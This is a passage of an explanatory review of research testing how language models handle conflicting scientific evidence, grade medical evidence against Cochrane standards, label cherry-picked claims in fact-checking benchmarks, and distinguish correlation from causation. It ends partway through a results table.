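Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested for both errors using 3,602 questions. Each comes with two to four abstracts, 3.85 on average, from PubMed, a database of medical research. The questions fall into four categories:

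| Category | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,440 | Interferon treatment is linked to a low white blood cell count, and adding another drug reduces the risk | Combine the findings |
| Apparent conflict | 901 | A form of cholesterol increases the release of a protein in artery muscle cells, but has a different effect in another cell type | Give the finding for the cells in question |
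| Substantive conflict | 780 | Some rat studies find that a heart hormone stimulates renin, a kidney enzyme, and others that it inhibits it | Choose one conclusion and mention the contrary findings |
| Insufficient evidence | 481 | The question is how sodium affects a hormone, but the abstracts cover only how the hormone affects sodium | Say that the abstracts do not answer the question |

For a substantive conflict, the reviewers chose the conclusion with the stronger evidence, judging only by what the abstracts reported. For example, they preferred a randomised trial to preliminary findings, and a direct measurement of the outcome to an indirect one. They kept a question only if one conclusion was clearly better supported, so this category is meant to contain only conflicts that better evidence settles. An answer that merely says the studies disagree is therefore wrong.

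The table shows how often six of the eight models reached the reviewers' conclusion when the researchers had told them the category and how to handle it.

| Model | Compatible | Apparent | Substantive | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 93% | 34% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 93% | 19% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95% | 93% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 92% | 10% | 100% |
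| Qwen3.6-35B | 89% | 77% | 4% | 99% |
| MedGemma-27B | 86% | 81% | 11% | 53% |

The models scored high on apparent conflicts partly because the questions named the relevant study condition, such as the type of cell. In a separate task, the models had to identify the category of conflict from a broader question that didn't name the condition. On average, they recognised only 48% of the apparent conflicts and 51% of the substantive ones. They mistook 35% of the substantive conflicts, which are real disagreements, for apparent ones.

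A language model sorted the 5,376 failed answers on substantive conflicts by cause. In 69% of them, the answering model had not chosen a main conclusion, although it was instructed to. Only 1.5% of the failures came from misreading the evidence. By contrast, Gemini 3.6 Flash avoided a choice in 32% of its failures and in 42% chose a different conclusion that at least one abstract supported.

Some of those choices may be as good as the reviewers'. One question is how a variant of the MTHFR gene affects the risk of colorectal cancer. The reference answer is that the variant raises the risk. Gemini's answer, that it lowers the risk, was marked wrong even though it cited a meta-analysis among the abstracts. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies and is normally stronger evidence than any one of them.

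The researchers' method for producing the reference answers adds to the doubt. A formula first generated an answer for each conflict. It gave original research a starting weight of 0.65 and reviews 0.62, and did not separate randomised trials from animal studies. Two reviewers then checked the category, the answer and its support against the abstracts. They agreed on about 88% of these yes-or-no decisions, but two people who each approved nine items in ten at random would agree on 82%. After this review and a final check by a language model, 1,440 of the 1,500 proposed compatible questions remained, but only 780 of the 1,500 proposed substantive conflicts did.

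An answer that makes no choice also fails under the marking rules, "even if scientifically defensible". The figures of 4% to 34% therefore measure agreement with one policy for resolving conflicts and probably understate how often the answers were reasonable. The evidence that models hedge is stronger, because most of the models avoided a choice even when explicitly told to make one.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues ran several models, including Gemini and GPT-6.1 Terra, with little or no reasoning. More reasoning might help, although MiniMax-M3.1-Flash used its default reasoning and matched only 13% of the reference conclusions. The original prompt also prohibited "quality rankings", which models could have interpreted as a ban on comparing studies. When the researchers explicitly allowed comparisons of study design, Qwen3.6-35B's agreement on 100 questions rose only from 6% to 9%, a difference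 that could be due to chance.

### The record on AVeriTeC's conflicting label

Between 6% and 8% of AVeriTeC's claims carry the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Schlichtkrull and colleagues report that their first system, in 2023, had an F1 score of only 0.10 on this label, and 0.15 when it received the annotators' evidence. The system overused the label, applying it whenever one piece of evidence seemed to support the claim and another to refute it. Even with the annotators' evidence, nine out of ten of these verdicts were wrong, often because the system had treated background information as a refutation. The F1 score for gpt-3.5-turbo on this label was 0.02.

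In the 2024 competition, Team Papelo's system was more accurate when it couldn't label evidence as conflicting. According to *Multi-hop Evidence Pursuit Meets the Web* (2024), the system was right on 41.5% of 200 claims when it could choose from all four labels, with an F1 of 0.07 on the conflicting one. Versions restricted to "supported" and "refuted" were right on 70.5% to 72%, so the team dropped the other two labels. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes an attempt to train a separate detector for cherry-picking, but the detector failed to learn the task because fewer than 7% of the training claims had the conflicting label.

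Seven teams entered the 2025 competition, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. According to Pavlíček and colleagues, none of the teams' systems scored above 0.1 on either the conflicting label or "not enough evidence". There seem to be no newer competition results for the conflicting label on text claims, but separate experiments have tested newer models.

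Xu (2026) gave four models 150 of the conflicting claims and the annotators' evidence in *Cherry-pick Override*. The main prompt contained a detailed explanation of when the label for conflicting evidence applies, three examples, and an instruction not to reduce such cases to "refuted". A neutral prompt only named and briefly defined the four labels. Xu turned reasoning off or set it to the minimum in the models that allow this.

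| Model | Chose "conflicting", detailed prompt | Picked a side, detailed prompt | Picked a side, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 72% | 21% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% | 30% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 61% | 29% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 37% | 48% | 63% |

With good evidence and a precise definition, newer models can score much higher than an F1 of 0.1. GPT-5.6 Terra also labeled 9% of the supported and refuted claims as conflicting. In 1,000 claims with the same mix of labels as AVeriTeC's development set, it would correctly identify about 47 of the 76 conflicting claims and wrongly label about 77 others as conflicting, for an F1 a little under 0.5. This isn't comparable to a competition score because the model didn't have to find the evidence.

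Pavlíček and colleagues found much weaker results with four open models from 2026, which each identified between zero and seven of 45 conflicting claims. The unrelated passages in their evidence packets and the difference in prompts may explain part of the gap. Larger models did not do better. The 27B version of Qwen 3.5 found one conflicting claim, while the 9B version found seven. The 27B version also answered "not enough information" on 151 of the test's 300 claims, although only 45 had that label.

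A model may pick a side even when it can identify the conflict. In a separate request, Xu asked the models whether the evidence contained material support and material refutation, with a quotation for each. Among the claims with conflicting evidence on which each model had picked a side, GPT-5.6 Terra found both for 29 of 44 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. Xu concludes that the models recognised the conflict but that it did not change their verdicts. However, a model could also find evidence on both sides and judge one side stronger, as a checker should when better evidence settles the matter.

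Making the models list the evidence for and against a claim before judging it generally made them less likely to pick a side on conflicting claims, but more likely to report a conflict wrongly. GPT-5.6 Terra picked a side on 18% of the conflicting claims, down from 29%, but wrongly called 20% of the supported and refuted claims conflicting, up from 9%. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a similar but smaller trade-off. Only gpt-oss-120b picked a side on fewer conflicting claims without wrongly reporting more conflicts.

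### Do people agree on which evidence conflicts?

Schlichtkrull and colleagues had a second group of annotators redo 100 AVeriTeC claims. Agreement was 0.619, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which corresponds to the same verdict on about 71 claims. They did not report agreement for each label, and a random sample of 100 would contain only six or seven claims labeled as having conflicting evidence.

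The label covers both disagreement between sources and claims that mislead by omission, where the evidence may not be divided. The form for human evaluators in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) mentions only claims with "both supporting and refuting evidence", so someone following it could label a cherry-picked statistic "supported".

In other cases, the right label depends on how one reads the claim. AVeriTeC labels "face masks cause hypoxia" as conflicting because the evidence refutes it for healthy people but qualifies this for patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Xu counts this as an error, but the two findings concern different groups of people, so they may not conflict. A checker who takes the claim to be about people in general could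 reasonably call it refuted.

Xu also had two reviewers independently relabel 20 claims using the same written rules. They chose the same label for ten. One reviewer labeled three claims as having an unresolved conflict and the other labeled two, but none of the same claims. After discussion, they kept that label for one of the five. Twenty claims are too few to estimate an error rate, and Xu did not complete the larger review planned.

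Some of the difficulty comes from the claims themselves. One person separately read the 20 claims without their evidence and judged nine too vague to be true or false as written. Four gave no time period, and four used words such as "secure" or "unfair" without a standard for applying them. More evidence would not settle such a claim until someone decided what it meant.

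## Can a model apply the standards by which experts grade evidence?

Medicine has detailed written rules for deciding how much a body of research proves. Researchers apply them in systematic reviews, which gather and weigh all the relevant studies on one question. Many of the most respected reviews come from Cochrane, an international non-profit. Cochrane reviews state their conclusions in a standard form, which makes them a convenient test for language models. A model that can grade evidence should usually reach the same conclusion as the reviewers when given the same studies.

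### How medicine grades evidence

Cochrane's reviewers use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Each rating covers all the studies on one outcome, so the same review can include a high rating for pain relief and a low one for side effects.

Evidence from randomised trials usually starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies with a low one. In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the treatment, so the groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. In an observational study, patients or their doctors choose, so the people who get the treatment may have been healthier to begin with.

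Reviewers then lower the rating if they find any of five problems:

- **Risk of bias:** faults in how a study was run could have pushed its result in one direction. For example, patients who know they are getting the real drug may report feeling better.
- **Inconsistency:** the studies' results differ and nobody can explain why.
- **Indirectness:** the studies cover different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question.
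- **Imprecision:** the studies are so small that the true effect could be large, absent or even harmful.
- **Publication bias:** researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

They can also raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when an effect is very large.

Suppose three randomised trials test a throat spray for colds. In each, 20 people get the spray and 20 get nothing, and a week later the researchers ask whether they are still ill. Each trial finds 5 people still ill with the spray and 8 without it. Across all three trials, 15 out of 60 people are still ill with the spray and 24 out of 60 without it, a reduction of more than a third.

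The evidence starts at high certainty because the trials are randomised. It drops one level for risk of bias, because participants knew whether they had the spray and judged their own recovery. It drops another for imprecision, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a 63% reduction to a 7% increase. The certainty is therefore low. All three trials agree, which avoids a further downgrade for inconsistency but doesn't fix the other problems, because trials with the same flaw can all be wrong in the same direction.

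The rating also affects how reviewers word the conclusion. They write that a treatment "reduces" illness if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate and "may reduce" it if low. If the certainty is very low, they write that the evidence is very uncertain. Reviewers could say at most that the spray may help, but a checker who only counted studies would say that all three trials support it.

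### Giving models the reviewers' studies

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presents MedEvidence, a test of 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The researchers gave 24 models the studies the reviewers had used, so the models did not have to search for them.

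The models could also answer "uncertain effect", meaning that the reviewers analysed the results but could not draw a conclusion, or "insufficient data", meaning that the studies had too little data to analyse.

DeepSeek V3 had the highest accuracy, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. The margin of error was about six points, so the two effectively tied. Reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, did worse than V3, while a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B did better than the standard one. Extra training on medical text never improved a model's score and usually lowered it.

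Some of the lowest scores reflect formatting problems. Eight models gave a valid answer to fewer than 60% of the questions. Even DeepSeek V3 lost credit on one question because it put asterisks around the correct answer.

The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect". Models with an overall accuracy above 40% rarely answered "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference". These conclusions are very different, because "no difference" requires studies good enough to rule out an important effect.

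One question was whether daily testing at school, for pupils and staff who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19, led to more infections than ten days of isolation. The reviewers had one study and called the effect uncertain, because many staff test results were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", based on the study's result for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections. Even that result was compatible with anything from 25% fewer infections to 22% more. All 24 models got the question wrong, although the study's full text was available.

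The models' accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak findings, which fits with evidence that other models accept altered medical trials and impossible statistics. But part of the trend is explained by differences in the correct answers, since "uncertain effect" is more often the right answer when the evidence has low certainty.

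Agreement among the studies seemed to matter even more, though the researchers measured it with DeepSeek V3 itself. They showed the model one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model gave the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions when every study agreed and on 41% when none did. The 92% is partly a result of this method, because the model had already answered those questions correctly from each study alone.

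Several small trials can each be inconclusive but show a clear effect when reviewers combine their results, so a lack of agreement among studies doesn't always mean that the evidence is poor. In the answers that Polzak and colleagues examined, DeepSeek V3 described the studies one by one and made no clear attempt to combine their results.

In a prompt with expert guidance, the researchers also told each model to act as a Cochrane author, summarise each study's design and participants, and assign a level of evidence from a table. The model then answered from these summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

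This is a weak test of whether models can follow expert standards when someone explains them. The table mainly ranks types of study, from reviews of randomised trials down to expert opinion, so it does little to separate a good trial from a poor one. The summaries may also have left out details that the models needed.

### Internal signals and stated grades

A model could contain information about the strength of evidence without expressing it in its answers. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested this on 22 open models from 2025 or earlier, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The test used 20,611 medical claims, each graded for the strength of its evidence. The claims were short statements, such as a trial's main finding, and the models did not see the studies behind them.

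The experiment compared two ways of getting a grade from the same model:

1. The model reads a claim, and a simple classifier, trained on 14,425 other claims, predicts the grade from the model's internal numbers.
2. In a separate request, the model has to rate the strength of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low.

For the median model, the classifier was right on 47% of 3,093 new claims. The grades the models stated were right only 22% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. The stated grades were also almost unrelated to the recorded ones, so the models were not simply too strict or too lenient.

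The classifier's 47% accuracy is slightly lower than a program would get by always answering "low", since about 49% of the test claims had that grade. The classifier scored 0.72 for how well it separated the grades, a more informative measure on which guessing scores 0.5. It therefore did well above chance but is far from reliable.

A bigger problem is that 19,870 of the 20,611 grades are not GRADE ratings. They are based on automatic risk-of-bias scores from a database of randomised trials. Tayebi Arasteh divided the trials into three bands by score and labelled the best band "moderate", the middle one "low" and the worst "very low". A model that sees only a trial's main finding has little chance of working out the trial's band, and a doctor would have the same difficulty. The poor grades the models gave are therefore weak evidence of whether they could apply GRADE to actual studies.

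Tayebi Arasteh also tested whether the internal signal only reflected wording. A program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 0.79, better than the classifiers that used the models' internal numbers, and adding those numbers to the program lowered its score. When trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, the classifier scored 0.52, close to guessing. It had apparently learned which vocabulary went with which grade in a particular source.

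Another control separated strength of evidence from truth. The two can differ, as with the 395 once-standard medical practices in the collection that later trials overturned. In the full collection, the internal signal for strong evidence also predicted whether a claim was true, with a score of 0.84. Tayebi Arasteh then built a set with equal numbers of true and false claims at each grade, and the score fell to 0.50, so the signal is not a hidden measure of truth. But it may partly reflect a claim's source, because the high-grade and low-grade claims in the balanced set came largely from different sources.

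Tayebi Arasteh is right that nobody should rely on the grades these models state. It is less clear that the models "carry" an unstated judgement about evidence, because a program with no medical knowledge could extract more from the words alone. Such a program might still be useful for cheaply flagging claims for a person to check.

### Do a model's answers support its risk-of-bias rating?

Risk of bias is easier to test because the rules are more explicit. Cochrane's current tool for randomised trials, called RoB 2, works in three steps:

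1. Reviewers answer up to 22 questions about the trial, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. They skip some questions depending on earlier answers.
2. A decision chart converts the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk" in each of five areas. These are randomisation, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting.
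3. The overall rating is normally the worst of the five. It can be higher if several areas raise some concerns.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, gave ten models 626 of these assessments, which experts had already completed. The models answered the questions and gave ratings directly. The researchers used code to apply the decision chart to each model's answers and compared the resulting ratings with those the model gave directly. The table shows the eight models for which they also report agreement with the experts.

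| Model | Area ratings that fit its answers | Assessments with every step consistent | Direct ratings that match experts | Ratings by code that match experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 45% | 68% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84% | 38% | 64% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 30% | 61% | 66% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 24% | 55% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80% | 19% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 62% | 1% | 46% | 67% |
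| Qwen3 32B | 51% | 1% | 35% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60% | 0% | 37% | 58% |

Huang and colleagues describe the low figures for complete consistency as a catastrophic compounding of errors. Much of the drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If each of five ratings has an 87.6% chance of fitting the answers, all five will fit only 0.876⁵ ≈ 52% of the time. An assessment also counts as inconsistent if the model answers even one question it should have skipped.

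Some of the supposed errors may not be errors. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro found some concerns in four of the five areas and rated the overall risk as high. Huang and colleagues count this as a serious violation because no single area was rated high, though they acknowledge that RoB 2 allows reviewers to raise the overall rating in such cases.

The last two columns show that Llama 4 Maverick's agreement with the experts rose from 46% to 67% when code applied the chart to its answers. The weaker models were evidently better at answering the detailed questions than at combining the answers, so it makes sense to have ordinary software combine them. The strongest models gained only three to five points, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained almost nothing. Even with this help, the best model disagreed with the experts on nearly three ratings in ten.

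A second test examined whether models base their ratings on the right evidence. It used 1,048 ratings from an older version of the tool, for which experts had quoted the sentences that justified each rating. The model had to pick the relevant sentences from a passage and give a rating. Huang and colleagues measured the overlap between the two sets of sentences:

overlap = sentences chosen by both / sentences chosen by either

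In the paper, a correct rating counts as a "blind guess" if the overlap is below 0.8. By this standard, between 32% and 48% of all the models' answers were blind guesses.

The overlap threshold is too strict to justify calling these ratings blind guesses. If an expert quoted one sentence and the model chose that sentence plus another, the overlap is only 0.5. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 cut Gemini 3 Flash's rate of blind guesses from 46% to 3%, so the model had found at least some of the experts' evidence in nearly all the cases where its rating was correct.

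The experts also did not always quote the best evidence. To support a rating about missing data in a trial of treatments for a skin disease, they quoted a sentence giving the number of patients the researchers had decided to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose two other sentences, one explaining how the researchers had filled in missing data. That explanation seems at least as relevant, but the overlap with the experts' quotation was zero.

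The opposite error, finding the right passage but judging it differently from the experts, is more worrying. When models chose almost the same sentences as the experts, they still gave a different rating in between 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 40% (Baichuan M2, a medical model) of cases.

### When models search for the evidence themselves

A fact-checker normally has to find the studies before grading them. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), four open models searched two databases of medical research and read abstracts. Its 65 questions come from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The reviews are newer than the published training cutoffs of the main commercial models, but the developers of the four tested models have not published training cutoffs for them.

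Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a checklist covering the direction and size of the effect, the certainty of the evidence, the wording, the harms and the sources.

In the first version of the test, the models could find the Cochrane review itself. Average scores ranged from 0.84 for Ornith 1.5 to 0.90 for Muse Glimmer, with Qwen 3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Super in between. The models failed to give the right direction of effect in only 3% to 7% of runs, and failed to state a certainty within one level of the reviewers' rating in 2% to 4%.

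The most common problem was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19% to 33% of runs. The wording was too strong in 78% of these answers. A typical answer correctly gave the certainty as low but then stated that a treatment "makes little or no difference", omitting the "may". Even when the model was given the review, 18% of its answers overstated the review's conclusion. A reader who saw only the first sentence of such an answer would mistake a tentative finding for a settled one.

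Some of these cases are less serious than others. Across both versions of the test, nearly half of the overstatements were plain claims of little or no difference. Gumus leaves physicians to decide whether those should lose credit.

High scores in the first version mostly show that a model can find and report an expert conclusion. The models retrieved the review in 83% to 87% of runs but only about 4% to 6% of the studies it cited. Only 2.3% of answers that used the review scored below the pass mark of 0.6, compared with 29.8% of those from runs that never found it. In one failed run, Qwen 3.8 read a 2020 Cochrane review but didn't look for the newer reviews mentioned in its record. The model reported low certainty, while the current review reports high certainty that there is no difference.

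The second version hid the Cochrane reviews and limited the models to research that was available when the reviewers did their search. On 40 questions, scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57, partly because some models kept searching until they ran out of messages, which left 43 of the 160 runs without an answer. Doubling the message limit raised two models' scores by about 0.29 on the affected questions, but both still scored far lower than they had with the review available.

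Without the review, the models were more often too cautious than overconfident. An AI assistant examined 17 failed answers and found that ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers did and two claimed too much. The models had usually reported the available abstracts faithfully but had not found enough evidence to justify the reviewers' rating.

These results are preliminary. Gumus drafted the scoring rules, and physicians' grades are not yet available to compare with the scores. Three language models used as judges agreed on most points but differed on when to penalise an irrelevant source. On the same sample of answers, one judge applied that penalty to 1% and another to 43%, which was enough to change the ranking of the tested models. Gumus tested only models that can run on a laptop, so the leading commercial models may do better.

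### Is agreement with Cochrane the right standard?

Cochrane's reviewers often had more information than the models. MedEvidence had the full text of only 114 of its 329 studies and used abstracts for the rest. An abstract may not explain how researchers assigned patients to groups or how many dropped out, and without those details nobody can judge the risk of bias properly. DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 points when it was given full texts where available, rather than abstracts alone. Many of the weakest models did worse with full texts, probably because they couldn't handle the length.

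Sometimes the models could not have reproduced the reviewers' reasoning. One question asked whether the drug methylphenidate reduces fatigue more than a placebo. The study's abstract reported a significant improvement with the drug and a smaller, non-significant one with the placebo. That does not show that the drug worked better, because the difference between the groups may be due to chance. The reviewers compared the groups directly and found no difference. DeepSeek V3 answered that the drug reduced fatigue, which was an error of reasoning. But the abstract gave no figures for the placebo group, so a model that refused to draw a conclusion would also have lost the point.

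MedEvidence also simplifies the reviewers' conclusions. It treats "may reduce" and "reduces" as the same answer, so a model can get full marks while ignoring the certainty of the evidence. It also treats "no significant difference" as "no difference". In one case, three trials had tested whether closing a small hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drug treatment does. None found a significant difference in its main analysis, though one came close and found a benefit in further analyses. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" and was marked wrong, though its answer was arguably more careful than the reference answer.

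Trained reviewers can also rate the same trial differently, so Cochrane has at least two people assess each trial and resolve their differences. The benchmarks use only the final conclusion. MedEvidence has no comparison with a second team of reviewers working from the same material, so it is unknown how far DeepSeek V3's 62.4% is below what people would achieve.

Conclusions also change as new trials appear. Gumus could compare the new review's conclusion with that of an earlier version for 29 of the questions in EvidenceAgentBench, and 11 of those conclusions had changed. A model that repeats the older conclusion may have graded the older evidence correctly, but its answer is out of date.

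It is sensible to judge a medical chatbot by whether it agrees with the latest review, since users need the best current conclusion. Testing whether a model can grade evidence also requires scoring its reasons. EvidenceAgentBench does this to a small extent by awarding a point for naming one of the reviewers' reasons for lowering the certainty of the evidence. The models missed that point in only 3% to 7% of runs, but they could usually copy the reason from the review.

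## Can a model tell correlation from causation?

Observational studies start with a low GRADE rating because the people who received a treatment may have differed from those who did not. Any claim that one thing caused another has the same weakness, including the councillor's claim that the bus lane cut accidents by a fifth. The lane and the fall in accidents came together, but this could happen in several ways even if the lane prevented nothing:

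- **Confounding.** A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. A new bypass could have taken traffic off the road, which gave the council room for a bus lane and also reduced accidents.
- **Reverse causation.** The accidents may have led to the lane. The year before it opened was unusually bad, which may have prompted the council to act. The number of accidents would probably have fallen anyway.
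- **Selection.** Suppose the council opened lanes on ten roads and scrapped the ones where accidents rose. Figures for the surviving lanes would show an improvement even if bus lanes had no effect.

A causal effect is identifiable if a researcher can work it out from the available data under stated assumptions. Suppose busy roads have 50 accidents a year and quiet roads have 20, with or without a bus lane. Councils prefer to put lanes on quiet roads, so 80% of the roads with a lane are quiet, compared with 20% of the others. The average numbers of accidents are then:

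with a lane: 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26

without a lane: 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44

Roads with a lane have 41% fewer accidents, although the lanes don't prevent any. If traffic is the only confounder, a researcher who knows which roads are busy can find the true effect of zero by comparing roads with and without a lane separately for busy and quiet roads. If nobody recorded the traffic, the effect is not identifiable. Data from a million more roads would not help, because they would show the same averages of 26 and 44 accidents.

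Language models could handle causal claims in three different ways. A model can recall a claim repeated in thousands of texts, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. It can deduce a cause from a list of correlations. It can also judge whether a particular dataset supports a causal conclusion, which is what a fact-checker needs when a claim is new. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, so the experiments on each need to be considered separately.

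### Deriving causes by logic

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test of pure logic called Corr2Cause. Each of its more than 200,000 items lists which variables correlate and which do not, then proposes a causal relationship. The variables are letters, so a model cannot rely on training text about topics such as smoking or traffic.

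In the simplest case, A and B are unrelated, but each of them correlates with C. It follows that A and B both cause C, provided that there are no hidden variables, no causal loops and no effects that cancel out by chance. The argument goes like this:

1. A and B are unrelated, so neither causes the other and nothing causes both.
2. A correlates with C, so there must be a direct link between them. The only other route would run through B, which has no link to A. The same reasoning gives a direct link between B and C.
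3. Suppose C caused A. If C also caused B, then A and B would correlate because they shared a cause. If B caused C instead, B would influence A through C, and they would correlate again. Both possibilities contradict the first step, so A must cause C. By the same argument, B causes C.

The assumptions matter because a hidden factor that influenced both A and C would make them correlate even if A did not cause C. Effects can also cancel out. A bus lane that prevented five car crashes a year and caused five bicycle crashes would look unrelated to the number of accidents.

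Correlations often do not show which variable causes which. Suppose A and B correlate, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of C. Then A may cause C, which causes B; B may cause C, which causes A; or C may cause both. "A causes C" is true only in the first arrangement. Corr2Cause counts a conclusion as valid only if it holds in every arrangement that fits the correlations, so the right answer here is "invalid".

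Jin and colleagues tested 17 models and found that they did little better than chance, and some did worse. According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), small models trained on a general test of logical inference often answered "no causation" to every question. Training on Corr2Cause examples raised one small model's F1 score to 0.95, but the score fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the questions, apparently because the model had learned the test's phrasing rather than the logic.

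Reasoning models changed the picture. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, gave OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 the 1,162 test items. Their prompt told the models to follow the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for inferring causes from correlations:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, then erase it if the two are unrelated, either overall or once other variables are known.
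2. Find the places where the argument about A, B and C applies, and draw the two arrows.
3. Draw any other arrows that these make necessary.
4. Check whether the proposed relationship holds in every diagram that is still possible.

The researchers tested all four steps in one prompt, then in a separate prompt for each step. The table compares the results with the earlier ones. F1 is for the "valid" label only.

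| Model | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 0.65 | 86% |
| o3-mini, one prompt | 0.66 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 0.80 | 93% |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 0.84 | 95% |

About 85% of the items are invalid, so F1 is a better guide than accuracy.

The comparison with GPT-4 is not entirely fair, because the newer models were told which algorithm to use. But instructions alone probably explain only a small part of the gain. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had already led five models through the same algorithm one question at a time. This helped, but Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar note that most of those models still had an F1 below 0.5.

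With separate prompts, o3-mini was almost perfect on the first two steps and scored 0.95 on the third. It scored 0.84 on the last step, which was to decide whether a conclusion held in every possible diagram. So the model could work out what the correlations implied and still accept a causal claim that they didn't settle.

### Seeing an effect where the rates are equal

A much easier calculation tripped up models from 2024. Psychologists measure how strongly an outcome depends on a possible cause with a quantity called ΔP:

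ΔP = P(outcome | cause) − P(outcome | no cause)

Suppose 30 of 40 patients who took a drug recovered, and 15 of 20 patients who did not take it also recovered. Then

ΔP = 30/40 − 15/20 = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

The recovery rate was the same with and without the drug, but twice as many people recovered with it as without it. Someone who only counted recoveries might therefore think the drug worked. People often make this mistake, which psychologists call the illusion of causality.

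In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios in which patients recovered at the same rate with or without a treatment (a ΔP of zero). Each scenario listed 20 to 100 patients and stated who had received the treatment and who had recovered. The models rated the treatment from 0 (ineffective) to 100 (totally effective), and the researchers counted any rating above 0 as a causal illusion.

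| Model | Average rating | Share of ratings at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

A rating above 0 is sometimes defensible. Some scenarios were about established treatments, such as paracetamol for fever, and a doctor would not stop believing in paracetamol because of one small group of patients. But the models rated invented medicines slightly higher, if anything, so background knowledge can't explain the results.

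The strict scoring also ignores chance. With 60 patients, as in the example above, a ΔP of zero is compatible with a true effect of about 23 percentage points in either direction. The accurate conclusion is that the data give no evidence of a benefit, but the models couldn't express this on the rating scale. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and they had no human comparison group. Even so, an average of 75.7 is too high for treatments that made no difference to recovery. However, the ratings can't show whether a model miscounted a long list of patients or misunderstood what the counts meant.

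Carro and colleagues are wrong to say that a causal relationship exists whenever ΔP is not zero. In the example of the busy and quiet roads, accidents were much rarer where there was a bus lane, although the lanes had no effect. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If doctors gave the drug mainly to the sickest patients, equal recovery rates might mean that it worked very well. ΔP measures an effect only if the two groups would otherwise have done equally well, as they usually would in a randomised trial.

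### Familiar words in a new question

Umbrella sales and traffic jams both rise in the monsoon season. A model that has often seen the three mentioned together may say that one causes another without considering how they are related. Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, tested for this with pairs of questions that use almost the same words but have opposite answers:

- Will an increase in umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season? (No)
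- Will the monsoon season cause an increase in umbrella sales and traffic jams? (Yes)

The researchers trained a model on one question from each pair and tested it on the other. A model that copied the answer from the most similar training question would be wrong nearly every time. They also wrote pairs in which the first question, rather than the second, has the answer "yes", so the model could not learn to always give one form of question the same answer. For example, typing practice increases typing speed, whether or not it is a city's budget week.

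All the results come from Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from 2024. Wang and colleagues compared the original model with three versions they had trained further. They trained the first only to give answers, and the second to write out a short causal argument as well. For the third, they gradually stopped training the model on the words of the argument, so that it would rely less on writing them out. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test questions of each kind.

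| Training | Shared cause | Chain of causes | Shared effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
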